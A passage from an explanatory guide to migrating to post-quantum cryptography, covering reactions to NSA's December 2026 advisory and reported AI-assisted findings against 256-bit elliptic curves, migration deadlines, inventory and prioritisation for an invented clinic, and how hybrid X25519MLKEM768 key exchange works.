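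Hurst trusts Valsorda's judgement but read the same list with less confidence. The NSA's May 2025 guidance already called for P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect those choices in the new advisory with or without a new attack. An inventory of everything outside the approved lists would include P-256 and omit RSA in any case. Matishak and Martin likewise note that the guidance does not describe the listed algorithms as broken or weakened, and that none of them were approved for national security systems.

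Hurst's reply explains the list, but it is less convincing about a footnote in which NSA allows 2,048-bit RSA for some legacy systems. P-256 is usually rated at 128 bits of security and RSA-2048 at only about 112. An adviser with no new information would be expected to tolerate P-256 before RSA-2048, but NSA did the reverse. The exception may only reflect old equipment that supports nothing else, so it is at most a hint that NSA had new information.

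Bellovin mostly agrees with Valsorda. He writes on SMBlog that some AI system has apparently produced an algorithm about good enough to threaten some of the curves, and that NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggests no comparable progress on factoring. Both statements are inferences. Bellovin also draws on Valsorda's reading of the advisory, so their opinions should not count as independent evidence.

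On 3 December, Google's browser team announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that it intends to make Chrome stop trusting certificate authority keys that use the P-256 curve from 15 March 2027, 102 days later. People who visit a website that still depends on one of these keys will get a full-page warning. Google also urges website operators to move their own keys off P-256. The notice sets no date for distrusting RSA keys. Google evidently takes the danger seriously, because the change risks breaking working websites. But it gives no cause beyond "increased urgency" and "emerging attacks", and refers readers to NSA's advisory for suitable replacements. Google may know about the findings, or it may only be following NSA.

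Press reports based on unnamed sources support this. The Financial Times cited two people who said the research did not break RSA-2048, according to bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). On 7 December the New York Times reported that Anthropic had found a flaw in elliptic-curve cryptography in October and that OpenAI had largely reproduced the result in November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026). However, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, included "anything that uses RSA" in his warning, as Constantin reported in *Prince* (2026). The Financial Times report contradicts him if he meant that RSA had been newly broken, though RSA remains just as exposed to a future quantum computer.

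This evidence makes a weakness in the 256-bit curves the most likely explanation, though neither the government nor the labs have confirmed it. The newspapers' sources may overlap, and none of the evidence shows how much strength the curves have lost or what resources an attack would require.

Hurst and Valsorda recommend the same next steps, so a migration team does not have to settle their disagreement. Under either reading, traffic that must stay confidential for years should move to hybrid key exchange now. The two readings differ more on signatures. If Q-Day is the only danger, an organisation can replace them over several years. But if an ordinary computer could forge signatures on a 256-bit curve, an attacker could impersonate a server or sign a false software update before Q-Day. Valsorda had previously left post-quantum signatures for later, but he now treats them as a current task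 because of this risk.

### The case for waiting

Before NIST finished its first post-quantum standards in 2024, the NCSC strongly advised against using draft versions in operational systems because the final versions might be incompatible. The signature scheme HAWK shows that such caution can be sensible. It was still only a candidate for standardisation when researchers weakened it with Claude in July 2026, and a separate team attacked it with another AI model by a different mathematical route (*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption*, 2026). Anyone who had adopted HAWK early would have had to remove it.

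ML-KEM and ML-DSA have been finished standards since August 2024, so the lack of a final standard is no longer a reason to wait for either. Products for post-quantum key exchange are also mature. According to Martin, Whitehouse told journalists that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic.

Valsorda describes ML-DSA signatures as nowhere near as widely available as hybrid key exchange. Google plans to secure the web's certificates with a new format, Merkle Tree Certificates, and expects certificate authorities to offer them very early in 2027. Until then, operators of ordinary public websites can prepare and test but cannot complete the migration to post-quantum signatures.

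Another argument for delay is that everyone who has moved to ML-KEM will have to move again if somebody finds a practical attack on structured lattices. But much of the work in a first migration is finding the old algorithms and making them replaceable, and a second migration can reuse that work. The NCSC gave similar advice in *Cryptographic agility* (3 December 2026), observing that cryptography is developing faster than people are used to and that organisations need to keep pace.

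Waiting for certainty about lattices could also take a very long time. Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM co-led the team behind two of NIST's chosen algorithms. He told Shao (2026), in *Days after Anthropic’s cryptography breakthrough, NSA urges national security systems to speed up*, that the new attack is too far from a practical one to say what single advance would close the gap. So nobody can name a result that would settle the question, and in the meantime anyone recording traffic under the old encryption can keep doing so.

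The fear of a second migration is most justified for hardware whose algorithms can't be changed. A company that buys such a device today may have to replace it when the old algorithm is broken, then replace its successor if ML-DSA is broken too. Hurst suggests asking the vendor to demonstrate how to change the algorithm the device uses to check its firmware. If this requires replacing the circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product.

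Soghoian objects to the panic of the first week of December, which he calls an expensive way to carry out major IT upgrades. Bitcoin, whose ownership records depend on elliptic-curve signatures, fell to a two-year low that week, although bloomingbit reported no public evidence that the findings could reveal the private keys of Bitcoin wallets. A company that changes its encryption in a panic may lock out customers or introduce a flaw that is easier to exploit than the old algorithm. The NCSC divided its timetable into phases with this danger in mind, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*. After the lattice papers appeared, it told organisations to keep to that timetable, Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*.

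These are good reasons to migrate in order of priority, but they give little support to waiting. The specialists Geller interviewed saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. NIST asked organisations to act urgently and carefully, starting with high-risk and critical systems.

Most individuals can leave the work to others. *Don't Panic!* (Lefkowitz, 2026), a programmer's post for ordinary phone and laptop users, advises them to turn on automatic updates and otherwise do nothing for now, but warns that they may have to update something quickly within the coming year. The invented online shop is in a similar position for any system its cloud provider maintains. The hospital cannot leave the work to others, because much of its old equipment will never receive a suitable update.

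Some people would wait because a large quantum computer may never exist. Whitehouse rejected this as a defence for missing the UK's deadlines. The undisclosed findings have also weakened the argument, because they are a separate reason to replace the older algorithms, even for people who doubt the quantum forecasts.

### The deadlines

Official timetables leave different amounts of time to migrate. US national security systems face the earliest government dates. NSA (2026) announced on 1 October that all new commercial equipment for these systems must be able to support quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027, and that by 2030 owners must phase out older systems that cannot. The NCSC's *Cyber chiefs unveil new roadmap for post-quantum cryptography migration* first set out the UK's dates, which apply more broadly. According to Silicon Republic's *UK cybersecurity agency releases post-quantum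 guidelines*, organisations should have found what needs upgrading and made a plan by 2028. Whitehouse insisted that the UK's deadlines "aren't optional", but the NCSC did not bring them forward.

Membrey reports that NIST will phase out vulnerable encryption after 2030 and ban it after 2035. But NIST's draft plan of November 2024 applied the earlier date only to weaker keys such as RSA-2048 and left P-256 acceptable until 2035. If a company relies on that distinction, Chrome could block its P-256 certificates years before NIST requires the company to act. NIST may also change its dates, since on 3 December it called for an urgent re-evaluation of existing projections in view of what AI tools can now do.

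Anthropic and OpenAI know what they found, and they have brought their own migrations forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. This suggests that they consider 2035 uncomfortably late for themselves. Both are unusually attractive targets and have large engineering staffs, so their schedule is a poor guide to what a hospital or a factory can safely achieve.

| Date | Who must act | What they must do | Source |
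|---|---|---|---|
| From January 2027 | Buyers and suppliers of new US national security systems | Ensure support for the algorithms in CNSA 2.0 | NSA |
| 15 March 2027 | Public websites that want Chrome's trust | Replace certificates that depend on a P-256 authority key | Google |
| First half of 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish migrating their own systems, with critical ones earlier | Anthropic |
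| 2028 | UK organisations | Identify what needs upgrading and have a migration plan | Silicon Republic |
| 2030 | Owners of US national security systems | Phase out older systems that cannot support the new algorithms | NSA |
| 2030 | Owners of US high-value assets and high-impact systems | Move key exchange to PQC under Executive Order 14412 | Matishak and Martin |
| End of 2030 | UK organisations with the highest-priority systems | Finish migrating those systems | Martin |
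| After 2030 | Organisations that follow NIST's standards | Phase out vulnerable public-key algorithms, weaker keys first | Membrey |
| 2031 | Owners of US high-value assets and high-impact systems | Move digital signatures to PQC under the same order | Matishak and Martin |
| 2035 | US federal agencies | Finish the whole migration under the same order | Matishak and Martin |
| 2035 | UK organisations | Finish migrating all systems, services and products | Infosecurity Magazine |
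| After 2035 | Organisations that follow NIST's standards | Stop using vulnerable public-key algorithms altogether | Membrey |

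## Finding the vulnerable encryption and deciding what to fix first

An organisation can meet these deadlines only if it knows where it uses the old algorithms. NSA's technical advisory of 2 December, *Immediate Actions to Push Toward Post-Quantum*, therefore begins with an inventory. gHale (2026), in *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, lists its six actions, which are in short:

1. Take an inventory of where the organisation uses cryptography.
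2. Move TLS services to TLS 1.3 with approved settings.
3. Set up post-quantum certificate authorities and roots of trust.
4. Replace or reconfigure certificates and code signing.
5. Update software and firmware so that they support PQC.
6. Triage the systems that nobody can upgrade, and watch the network for weak cryptography that remains.

NSA wrote this guidance for the owners, operators and vendors of US national security systems, such as military command systems, where the algorithms in CNSA 2.0 are compulsory. Civilian federal agencies must follow a separate White House memorandum, *M 26 15 Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), and remove as much of the quantum risk as they can by the end of 2030. Neither document binds a company that sells nothing to the government. NSA's threat model "is probably not your threat model", as Bellovin writes on SMBlog, so such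 a company has less reason to copy NSA's schedule or its choice of the largest keys, though it can still use the list of actions.

### What each action involves

The actions are listed roughly from quickest to most demanding, though a full inventory can take a large organisation months. NSA tells operators to record which algorithms each system uses for key exchange, signatures and certificates. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, finds it odd that NSA's examples of algorithms to look for omit RSA keys shorter than 3,072 bits, which are also missing from its approved lists. gHale quotes Shachar Hirshberg, chief executive of Artemis, as saying that 95% of the certificates the company sees at its customers still use RSA-2048 and that none are post-quantum. A team that searched only for NSA's examples would miss nearly all of those certificates. The inventory should also include P-384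 and RSA keys of 3,072 bits or more, which NSA accepts for now but a quantum computer would break.

An inventory never stays complete, because organizations keep adding systems. It is good enough to act on when someone can pick ten systems at random from network traffic or the finance department's invoices and find all ten in the inventory.

Moving a web service to TLS 1.3 is often a change of settings. The upgrade "often delivers immediate risk reduction", according to the iTnews report *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* (2026). One reason is that some TLS 1.2 connections send their secret encrypted under the server's long-term RSA key, so an attacker who breaks that key can read every recorded connection that used it. TLS 1.3 dropped this method and uses fresh secret numbers for each new key exchange, so an attacker has to break the recordings one at a time.

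A TLS 1.3 connection that uses only X25519 still has no protection against a quantum computer. Latacora's *The post-quantum right answers for December 2026* (2026), a short guide from a security consultancy, therefore recommends enabling the hybrid X25519MLKEM768 and then checking that a compatible client really negotiates it. The action is finished when every server passes that test and refuses older versions of TLS. For systems that do not yet offer post-quantum settings, NSA tells operators to use "the strongest approved classical options", a passage quoted in full by Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*

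The third action creates new roots of trust, the keys that a device accepts without further proof. They protect nothing on their own, but the fourth action has to wait for them because, as the R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) points out, nobody can issue new certificates until there is an authority to issue them. The third action is finished once a test device accepts a certificate from the new authority. The fourth takes much longer. Hurst explains that an attacker who can forge certificates under the old root can fool any device that still trusts that root, even if it also trusts the new one. The fourth action therefore ends when the last device stops trusting the old root, which may be years after the team installs the last new certificate.

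For many devices, the fifth action has to come before the fourth. A device whose software cannot check an ML-DSA signature will reject a certificate that carries one, so replacing the certificate first would cause an outage. Vendors often ship new features switched off, so after installing the update, the team needs to confirm in a test that the device uses the new algorithm.

The remaining equipment cannot be updated. Keenan Skelly, founder of Divergent Labs, gives gHale the examples of laptops, routers, firewalls and "the badge reader at the front door", whose cryptography the manufacturer set at the factory. The owner has to replace these devices, and Skelly says most organisations have not budgeted for it. Until then, the owner can move them to a separate part of the network and monitor their traffic. The two sides of a TLS connection agree on a key exchange method before encryption starts,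 so a sensor can log each weak choice without decrypting anything. It cannot detect firmware signature checks, which happen inside the device. The sixth action is complete only when the last of these devices is gone, but a manager can check at any time whether each one has an owner and a replacement date.

### What an inventory entry records

An invented clinic with two sites serves as the example from here on. Its patient portal sits behind a content delivery network, a company whose servers around the world receive visitors' requests and pass them on to the clinic's own server, known as the origin. The entry for that second connection might look like this:

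| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Link from the delivery network to the portal's origin server |
| Algorithm | Key exchange: P-256, over TLS 1.2. Certificate: RSA-2048 |
| Purpose | Encrypts test results and messages between patients and doctors |
| How long the data must stay secret | 25 years |
| Who can change it | The web contractor for the server, the clinic's IT manager for the delivery network's settings |
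| Vendor's readiness | The delivery network supports TLS 1.3 and hybrid key exchange with origin servers. The server software supports both too, but they are switched off |

The algorithm field has two parts because a server can combine a post-quantum key exchange with an old certificate, and a team that records only "TLS" will not know which of the two it still has to replace. The purpose shows whether the deadline for recorded data or the one for signatures applies.

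The field for who can change a system is easy to leave blank, but it may be the most useful one in an emergency. Latacora asks readers whether they would rather patch one thing or fifty if a break came out tomorrow, and advises them to list every place they would have to change and who can change it. If the clinic's web contractor left last year and nobody else has the password, the entry should say so.

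Filling in the table takes several methods. A scan from outside shows which encryption public servers negotiate. Public logs list the certificates issued for a web address and often reveal forgotten servers. Configuration files show how internal systems connect to each other. For a sealed product, the buyer usually has to ask the vendor.

### Questions for vendors

Skelly recommends asking every vendor in writing for its post-quantum roadmap, and adds that if a vendor has none, "that's your answer". A vague question tends to get a marketing brochure in reply, so the letter should ask about particular functions:

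- Which algorithms does the product use for key exchange, for signatures and for checking its own firmware?
- Which version will support ML-KEM and ML-DSA, when will it come out, and does it cost extra?
- Will the new algorithms be on by default, or does the customer have to enable them?
- Which cryptographic libraries does the product contain, and who updates them?
- Can the vendor demonstrate a change of the algorithm that checks the firmware?
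- How much memory and processing power will be left for later algorithms?

The buyer can compare the answers with what competitors offer. In January, CISA (2026) published a list of product categories in which post-quantum standards are already widely used or are being introduced, including cloud services, web software and endpoint security. A vendor in one of those categories that still has no date is behind its competitors. The maker of a specialised medical device may have better reasons for not having a date, but the clinic will own the device for longer than it keeps those other products.

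US agencies also need products whose cryptography has passed the government's FIPS 140-3 testing. R Street Institute reports that only 16 post-quantum implementations had this certification in September 2026, and sees no sign that testing is speeding up. Private buyers can treat the certificate as useful evidence of quality without requiring it.

### What inventories miss

The link in the clinic's example entry is a common gap. A visitor's browser makes one encrypted connection to the delivery network, which then makes a separate one to the origin. An administrator who tests the website from a browser sees only the first connection and may report that the portal is post-quantum, even though the same patient data also crosses the internet to the origin under P-256. Latacora advises checking both connections and whether outsiders can reach the origin directly, which would bypass any protection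 the delivery network provides.

Third-party libraries cause a similar mistake on a single computer. Many applications carry their own copy of a cryptographic library, so an administrator can update the operating system's copy without changing what the application uses. A version number in the inventory is reliable only if it belongs to the copy the application loads.

Embedded devices are hard to find because the people who buy them often don't think of them as computers. Even ordinary computers contain parts whose cryptography cannot be changed, such as the TPM, a security chip that stores private keys so that software cannot copy them. Garrett writes that most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. An inventory that lists only a laptop's operating system will show that the laptop can be upgraded, although the chip that proves its identity to the company network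 cannot.

Backups need a closer look because only some are vulnerable. Many backup programs encrypt the files with a random AES key and then encrypt that key with an RSA public key, so that only the holder of the private key can restore the files. Anyone who obtains the backup and later breaks the RSA key can read them. A program that derives its key from a long random password uses only symmetric encryption and needs no migration. *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers* (Valsorda, 2026) recommends one such program, restic, for online backups.

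Old data can also remain after the system that encrypted it is gone. gHale quotes John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, telling large technology companies to list the algorithms they used in the past and to ask whether earlier security incidents involved encrypted data that could now be at risk. A company whose encrypted customer database was stolen in 2021 may have decided then that it didn't need to tell anyone. Re-encrypting its own copy will not protect the stolen one, but the company can still change the passwords and account numbers in it.

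### A scoring rule for six systems

Once the list exists, NSA's next steps are to assess risk, then triage and implement. A simple rule can do this with three scores from 1 to 3:

- **Lifetime:** 1 if the data must stay secret for less than two years, 2 for two to ten years, 3 for longer. For a signature, count the years for which devices will trust the key.
- **Exposure:** 1 if the traffic stays inside the building, 2 if it passes through one known outside company, 3 if it crosses the public internet. For a signature, score the route by which a forgery would arrive.
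- **Difficulty:** 1 for a change of settings, 2 for an upgrade or a new contract, 3 for new hardware.

The priority is exposure × (lifetime + difficulty). The sum follows Mosca's inequality, which adds the years the data must stay secret to the years migration will take. A system that is hard to change therefore ranks higher, because work on it has to start earlier. Exposure multiplies the sum because a long-lived secret is in little danger if nobody can record it. The scores and the formula are invented for this example, and another organisation could reasonably choose others.

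| Clinic's system | Old algorithm | Lifetime | Exposure | Difficulty | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted tunnel between the two sites | 2,048-bit Diffie–Hellman (the exchange with powers) | 3 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Delivery network to origin server | P-256 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| Firmware check in infusion pumps | RSA-2048 signature | 3 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Backup tapes at a storage firm | AES key encrypted with RSA-2048 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
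| X-ray machine to image archive | RSA-2048 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Staff rota on an internal server | P-256 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The tunnel comes first because it carries whole patient records over the internet and needs a firewall upgrade. The delivery network link and the pumps tie at 12. The link goes ahead of the pumps because it needs only a settings change and uses a 256-bit curve, the kind of algorithm that the undisclosed findings most likely affect. The IT manager would probably fix the link in the same week rather than wait for the firewall upgrade.

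The pumps have the same score but need a different response. The clinic cannot change how the pumps check firmware, so for now it writes to the manufacturer, adds a requirement to its next purchase and makes sure only the manufacturer's engineer can install updates. The backup tapes come next. The clinic can encrypt new tapes with a new method as soon as it changes its software, but the old ones have to come back from the storage firm before anybody can re-encrypt them. The X-ray machine can stay until its normal replacement, and the rota can wait for a routine server update.

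The result depends most on exposure. If the IT manager finds out that the X-ray machine also sends images over the internet to an outside radiologist, its exposure rises from 1 to 3 and its priority from 6 to 18, which puts it at the top. The clinic will therefore gain more from tracing where its data goes than from debating whether an upgrade counts as a 2 or a 3.

The hardest cases are those where every fix creates a new problem. Garrett describes a company whose laptops hold P-256 keys in old TPMs. Switching the chips to RSA-2048 would make signing much slower, which matters if every connection needs a signature. A stronger key stored on the laptop's disk would be exposed to ordinary malware. Garrett estimates that extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. As long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, a weak key in the chip is probably safer than a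 strong key on the disk. But nobody outside the labs and the government knows what breaking P-256 costs, so a company in this position can only make a provisional choice and record what would change it.

The clinic also has security problems unrelated to cryptographic algorithms. Valsorda puts the move to ML-KEM and ML-DSA ahead of everything else in cryptography, but concedes that flaws letting an attacker run code on a machine might matter more. If the portal's server has such a flaw, an attacker can read the records today without breaking any encryption, so the clinic should fix that first.

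### An immediate call that begins with a list

In a commentary for the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, Mark Dalton complains of a "strange tension" in NSA's message. NSA calls for immediate acceleration in its press release, but most of the advisory describes work that will take months or years. Operators can make some of the changes at once by adjusting settings, and Dalton calls the rest a phased modernisation plan. He adds that any agency that needed this advisory to start its inventory had already ignored an executive order and a White House directive. NSA had given similar advice even earlier, in August 2023, when it told organisations to take an inventory and plan around their most sensitive systems.

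Dalton suggests reading "immediate" as an instruction to begin. He thinks leaders should find the money, talk to vendors and start the inventory now, but not push new algorithms onto equipment that can't handle them, because he expects that would cause outages. On that reading, the long list makes it more urgent to start early.

Hurst also points to who receives the advisory. A buyer writing a hardware contract this month may be choosing equipment that will run for twenty years, so the matter is urgent for them even if no attack is imminent. A public advisory gives the buyer something to cite when the purchasing department asks why the contract needs a new requirement. It also reaches all the vendors at once, and those that want to bid have to schedule the work sooner.

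These answers address most of the complaint, but a team could still go wrong by following the numbered list strictly in order. If it finished the inventory before upgrading any server, somebody could record months more of its traffic under the old key exchange. Valsorda tells anyone without post-quantum key exchange to start by adding it. The team already knows about its main website and remote-access system, so it can upgrade both while it searches for everything else.

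### Small and large organisations

For a small organisation that rents most of its systems, the inventory may fit on one page. Latacora recommends that most web applications use a managed delivery network or load balancer (a service that spreads visitors across several servers) with a modern TLS policy, so the provider can roll out fixes. Valsorda similarly recommends that developers in the cloud use their provider's load balancers and key management service. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, chief executive of the UK's NCSC, advising organisations to make sure they understand their cloud provider's plans. He recommends a measured approach for most users and systems.

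The small organisation still has work that no provider will do for it. It has to enable the new settings where the provider leaves them optional, check the link to any server of its own, find out how its backup keys are protected, and ask about the devices in its building. It does not need its own certificate authority. If it has no special hardware, a first pass may take only a few days.

A large organisation has to take all six actions, and it will need software to search its networks and code, because no single person knows every system. It usually runs a private certificate authority and signs software, so it cannot leave the third and fourth actions to a supplier. It also needs somebody with the authority to make departments act. In its memorandum, the White House tells agencies to build the migration into their existing governance, including how they manage assets and suppliers. A company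 can do the same by adding the inventory's fields to its existing equipment register and requiring them for every new purchase.

Some organisations have a lot of equipment but few staff to manage it. Chris Hickman, chief security officer of Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing certificates, told Otto that the challenge will be greatest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of money or staff. A regional water company, for example, may have two people looking after hundreds of controllers that nobody can update. It could start with the controllers that outsiders can reach through the internet or a supplier's remote connection, and use the inventory to justify a budget for replacing the rest.

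## Protecting connections with hybrid key exchange

The clinic's two most urgent systems, the tunnel between its sites and the delivery network's link to the portal, both need a new key exchange because somebody could be recording patient data on either of them today. The usual remedy is a hybrid, in which the two computers run an older exchange and ML-KEM together and derive one key from both results. The standard hybrid on the web is X25519MLKEM768. Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues (2026) specified it in August in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that maintains TLS, published as RFC 10024. RFC 10024 applies a general method from *Hybrid Key Exchange in TLS 1.3* (Stebila, Fluhrer and Gueron, 2026), published a month earlier.

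### One handshake

A browser opens a TLS 1.3 connection with a message that lists the key exchanges it supports and includes its half of the ones it prefers. For X25519MLKEM768, the browser makes two fresh key pairs, one for X25519 and one for ML-KEM-768, and puts both public keys in the message, one after the other.

The ML-KEM public key is 1,184 bytes. Most of that is the right-hand sides of 768 noisy equations, which at 12 bits each come to 1,152 bytes. The other 32 bytes are a random seed, which both computers expand into the 2,304 numbers that determine the table of coefficients, so the browser doesn't need to send the table. The X25519 public key adds 32 bytes, for a total of 1,216.

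The server first checks that the ML-KEM key is well formed and ends the connection if it isn't. It then picks 32 random bytes and encrypts them with the browser's equations into a 1,088-byte ciphertext, by the same principle as the one-bit example with x = 4 and y = 7. It hashes the random bytes together with the browser's public key to get a 32-byte secret. A hash function turns any input into a short output that looks random and changes completely if one bit of the input changes. The server also makes its own X25519 key pair and combines its private number with the browser's X25519 key to get a second 32-byte secret. It returns the ciphertext and its X25519 public key, 1,120 bytes in all.

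The browser decrypts the ciphertext, hashes the result in the same way and completes the X25519 exchange. Both sides now hold the same two secrets, and neither has crossed the network in readable form.

The two sides then join the secrets end to end, ML-KEM's first, into a string of 64 bytes. TLS 1.3 already has a procedure that turns the result of a key exchange into encryption keys, and the 64 bytes simply take the place of the usual 32:

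1. A hash-based function called HKDF-Extract mixes the 64 bytes with a value from the previous stage and produces the "handshake secret".
2. From the handshake secret and a hash of the messages so far, both sides derive the keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, including the server's certificate.
3. A further round of the same function produces the "main secret", from which both sides derive the keys for the actual data.

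### Why one sound half is enough

Suppose the secrets were two-digit numbers, 62 from ML-KEM and 14 from X25519, so that the joined string is 6214. An attacker who has broken X25519 knows that the string ends in 14 but still has a hundred candidates, from 0014 to 9914. Each candidate hashes to an unrelated key, so knowing half the string doesn't reveal half the key. In the real exchange the unknown half has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and the same reasoning applies if the attacker has broken ML-KEM instead.

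A design that took the first half of the encryption key straight from ML-KEM and the second half from X25519 would lose this property, because breaking either scheme would reveal half the key and leave a much smaller search for the rest. The hash prevents this. The proof that Stebila and colleagues rely on assumes that the hash function's output stays unpredictable as long as either of its inputs does. Cryptographers generally believe this of the functions TLS uses.

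The recipe also requires each secret to have a fixed length. If lengths could vary, 12 followed by 3 and 1 followed by 23 would both give 123. Variable lengths have also led to timing attacks on older versions of TLS. ML-KEM and the curves produce fixed-length secrets, so X25519MLKEM768 avoids both problems.

A weak random number generator can defeat both halves of the hybrid at once. The browser recovers the server's 32 random bytes exactly, so a malicious client sees raw output from the server's generator. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn that if the generator is weak, the client may be able to work out its internal state and, from that, the server's private number for X25519. They also warn against copying the construction into other protocols, because its security analysis depends on TLS 1.3 including a record of all the handshake messages when it derives keys.

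### Size, time and failed connections

RFC 10024 defines three hybrids. P-256 and P-384 appear in their names as SecP256r1 and SecP384r1.

| Key exchange | Browser sends (bytes) | Server returns (bytes) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 alone | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| X25519MLKEM768 | 1,216 | 1,120 | 2,336 |
| SecP256r1MLKEM768 | 1,249 | 1,153 | 2,402 |
| SecP384r1MLKEM1024 | 1,665 | 1,665 | 3,330 |

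X25519MLKEM768 adds 2,272 bytes to each new connection, or about 2.3 gigabytes per million connections. The extra bytes take 18 milliseconds to send on a 1-megabit-per-second link. On a 50-kilobit-per-second link, they take more than a third of a second, which may matter for a remote sensor that opens a new connection for every reading. The sensor can avoid most of this delay by keeping one connection open.

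The extra computation hardly matters on ordinary computers. ML-KEM-768 takes a modern processor a few hundredths of a millisecond, usually less than X25519 does.

In 2016, Google measured the effect on real Chrome users of a hybrid of X25519 and NewHope, an earlier lattice scheme. The median connection took one millisecond longer, the slowest 5% took 20 milliseconds longer and the slowest 1% took 150 milliseconds longer. NewHope's messages were about 70% larger than ML-KEM-768's, so those figures probably overstate the delay on slow connections today. When Chrome introduced a hybrid with Kyber on desktop computers, its engineers measured an increase of about 4% in the median handshake time. Most website visitors would not notice either difference.

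Failed connections caused more trouble. With X25519 alone, the browser's opening message usually fits into one network packet, which holds roughly 1,400 bytes. With the hybrid, the message needs a second packet. Some servers and firewalls could only handle a message that arrived in one packet, and they dropped the connection when it came in two. The TLS standard never allowed this, but the mistake stayed hidden for years because hardly any browser had sent a message long enough to expose it. In 2023 Cloudflare tested its customers' servers and found that well under 1% failed in this way. When Chrome turned the hybrid on for all desktop users in April 2024, some administrators found that their staff could no longer reach certain sites.

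Vendors have since fixed many of these products, but an organisation with old firewalls should expect a few failures and test for them before a general rollout. Some administrators responded in 2024 by turning the hybrid off in their browsers' settings. They should check that it is back on, because a browser with the hybrid turned off keeps using X25519 alone without warning the user.

### What each half protects

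How much the hybrid helps depends on which half fails and when. In the table, a half "fails" if an attacker can break it in practice. The curve always fails after Q-Day. The first column refers to when the attacker tries to read the traffic, so a connection recorded in 2027 moves into the bottom two rows once Q-Day arrives.

| Attacker tries to read | ML-KEM-768 | X25519 | With X25519 alone | With ML-KEM alone | With the hybrid |
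|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Q-Day | Holds | Holds | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Before Q-Day | Fails | Holds | Secret | Exposed | Secret |
| Before Q-Day | Holds | Fails | Exposed | Secret | Secret |
| Before Q-Day | Fails | Fails | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |
| After Q-Day | Holds | Fails | Exposed | Secret | Secret |
| After Q-Day | Fails | Fails | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed |

The hybrid is never worse than either scheme alone. It is better than X25519 in two rows, including the one that matters most for long-lived data, where ML-KEM holds after Q-Day. It is better than ML-KEM in only one row, where ML-KEM fails before Q-Day.

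Hybrid key exchange has already protected connections whose post-quantum scheme was later broken. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of X25519 and SIKE, a post-quantum scheme not based on lattices, on real browser connections. In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a SIKE key in about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Anyone who had recorded the test connections still had to break X25519 to read them.

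Including X25519 in the hybrid also protects against mistakes in ML-KEM software. X25519 code has been used and reviewed for many years, while most ML-KEM code is new. In 2023, researchers found that several libraries for Kyber, ML-KEM's predecessor, used a division whose running time depended on the secret key, so an attacker who could time many operations with the same key might recover it. Using fresh keys for every connection makes this attack much harder in TLS, but other mistakes might be exploitable even if each key is used only once.

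If ML-KEM is broken, the curve only delays exposure of data that must stay secret past Q-Day. Suppose an ordinary computer could break ML-KEM from 2031 and Q-Day came in 2039. A patient record that the clinic sent in 2027 should stay secret until 2052. An attacker who had recorded the connection could read the record from 2031 if the clinic had used ML-KEM alone, or from 2039 if it had used the hybrid. The curve would delay exposure by eight years, but the record would still be exposed for the last 13 years that it should stay secret.

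In the usual hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM, X25519 gives no useful protection against the kind of quantum attack that Anthropic published, because any quantum computer that could run an improved version against ML-KEM could almost certainly break X25519 first. The hybrid therefore does little for an organisation worried mainly about the lattice papers, though X25519 would help if somebody found a practical attack on ML-KEM for ordinary computers.

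The protection may also be weaker today than the designers intended. If the undisclosed findings have weakened the 256-bit curves, as seems likely, the third row may already describe some well-funded attackers, and ML-KEM would be the only strong half against them. That is a reason to add ML-KEM quickly wherever connections still rely on X25519 alone.

### A stronger curve or a second post-quantum scheme

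One response is to use SecP384r1MLKEM1024, which pairs a larger curve with the largest version of ML-KEM. Kwiatkowski and colleagues intend it for high-security environments. It adds 994 more bytes to each connection than X25519MLKEM768 does, and P-384 takes noticeably more computation than X25519. If the new weakness affects only curves of about 256 bits, the larger curve restores the protection in the table's second row. The larger curve doesn't help after Q-Day, because longer elliptic-curve keys do little to slow a quantum computer.

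A public website can't require SecP384r1MLKEM1024, because browsers offer X25519MLKEM768 by default and a server that refused X25519MLKEM768 would lose most of its visitors or push them back to an older key exchange. SecP384r1MLKEM1024 suits connections where one organisation controls both ends, such as a link between two data centres.

Government buyers may have another reason to choose it. NIST's rules for deriving keys require the first of the two joined secrets to come from an approved scheme, running in software certified by government testing. In X25519MLKEM768 the ML-KEM secret comes first, so the ML-KEM code must be certified. The other two hybrids put the curve secret first, so their ML-KEM code doesn't need certification. An agency with certified P-384 software can therefore add ML-KEM without waiting for the slow certification of post-quantum products.

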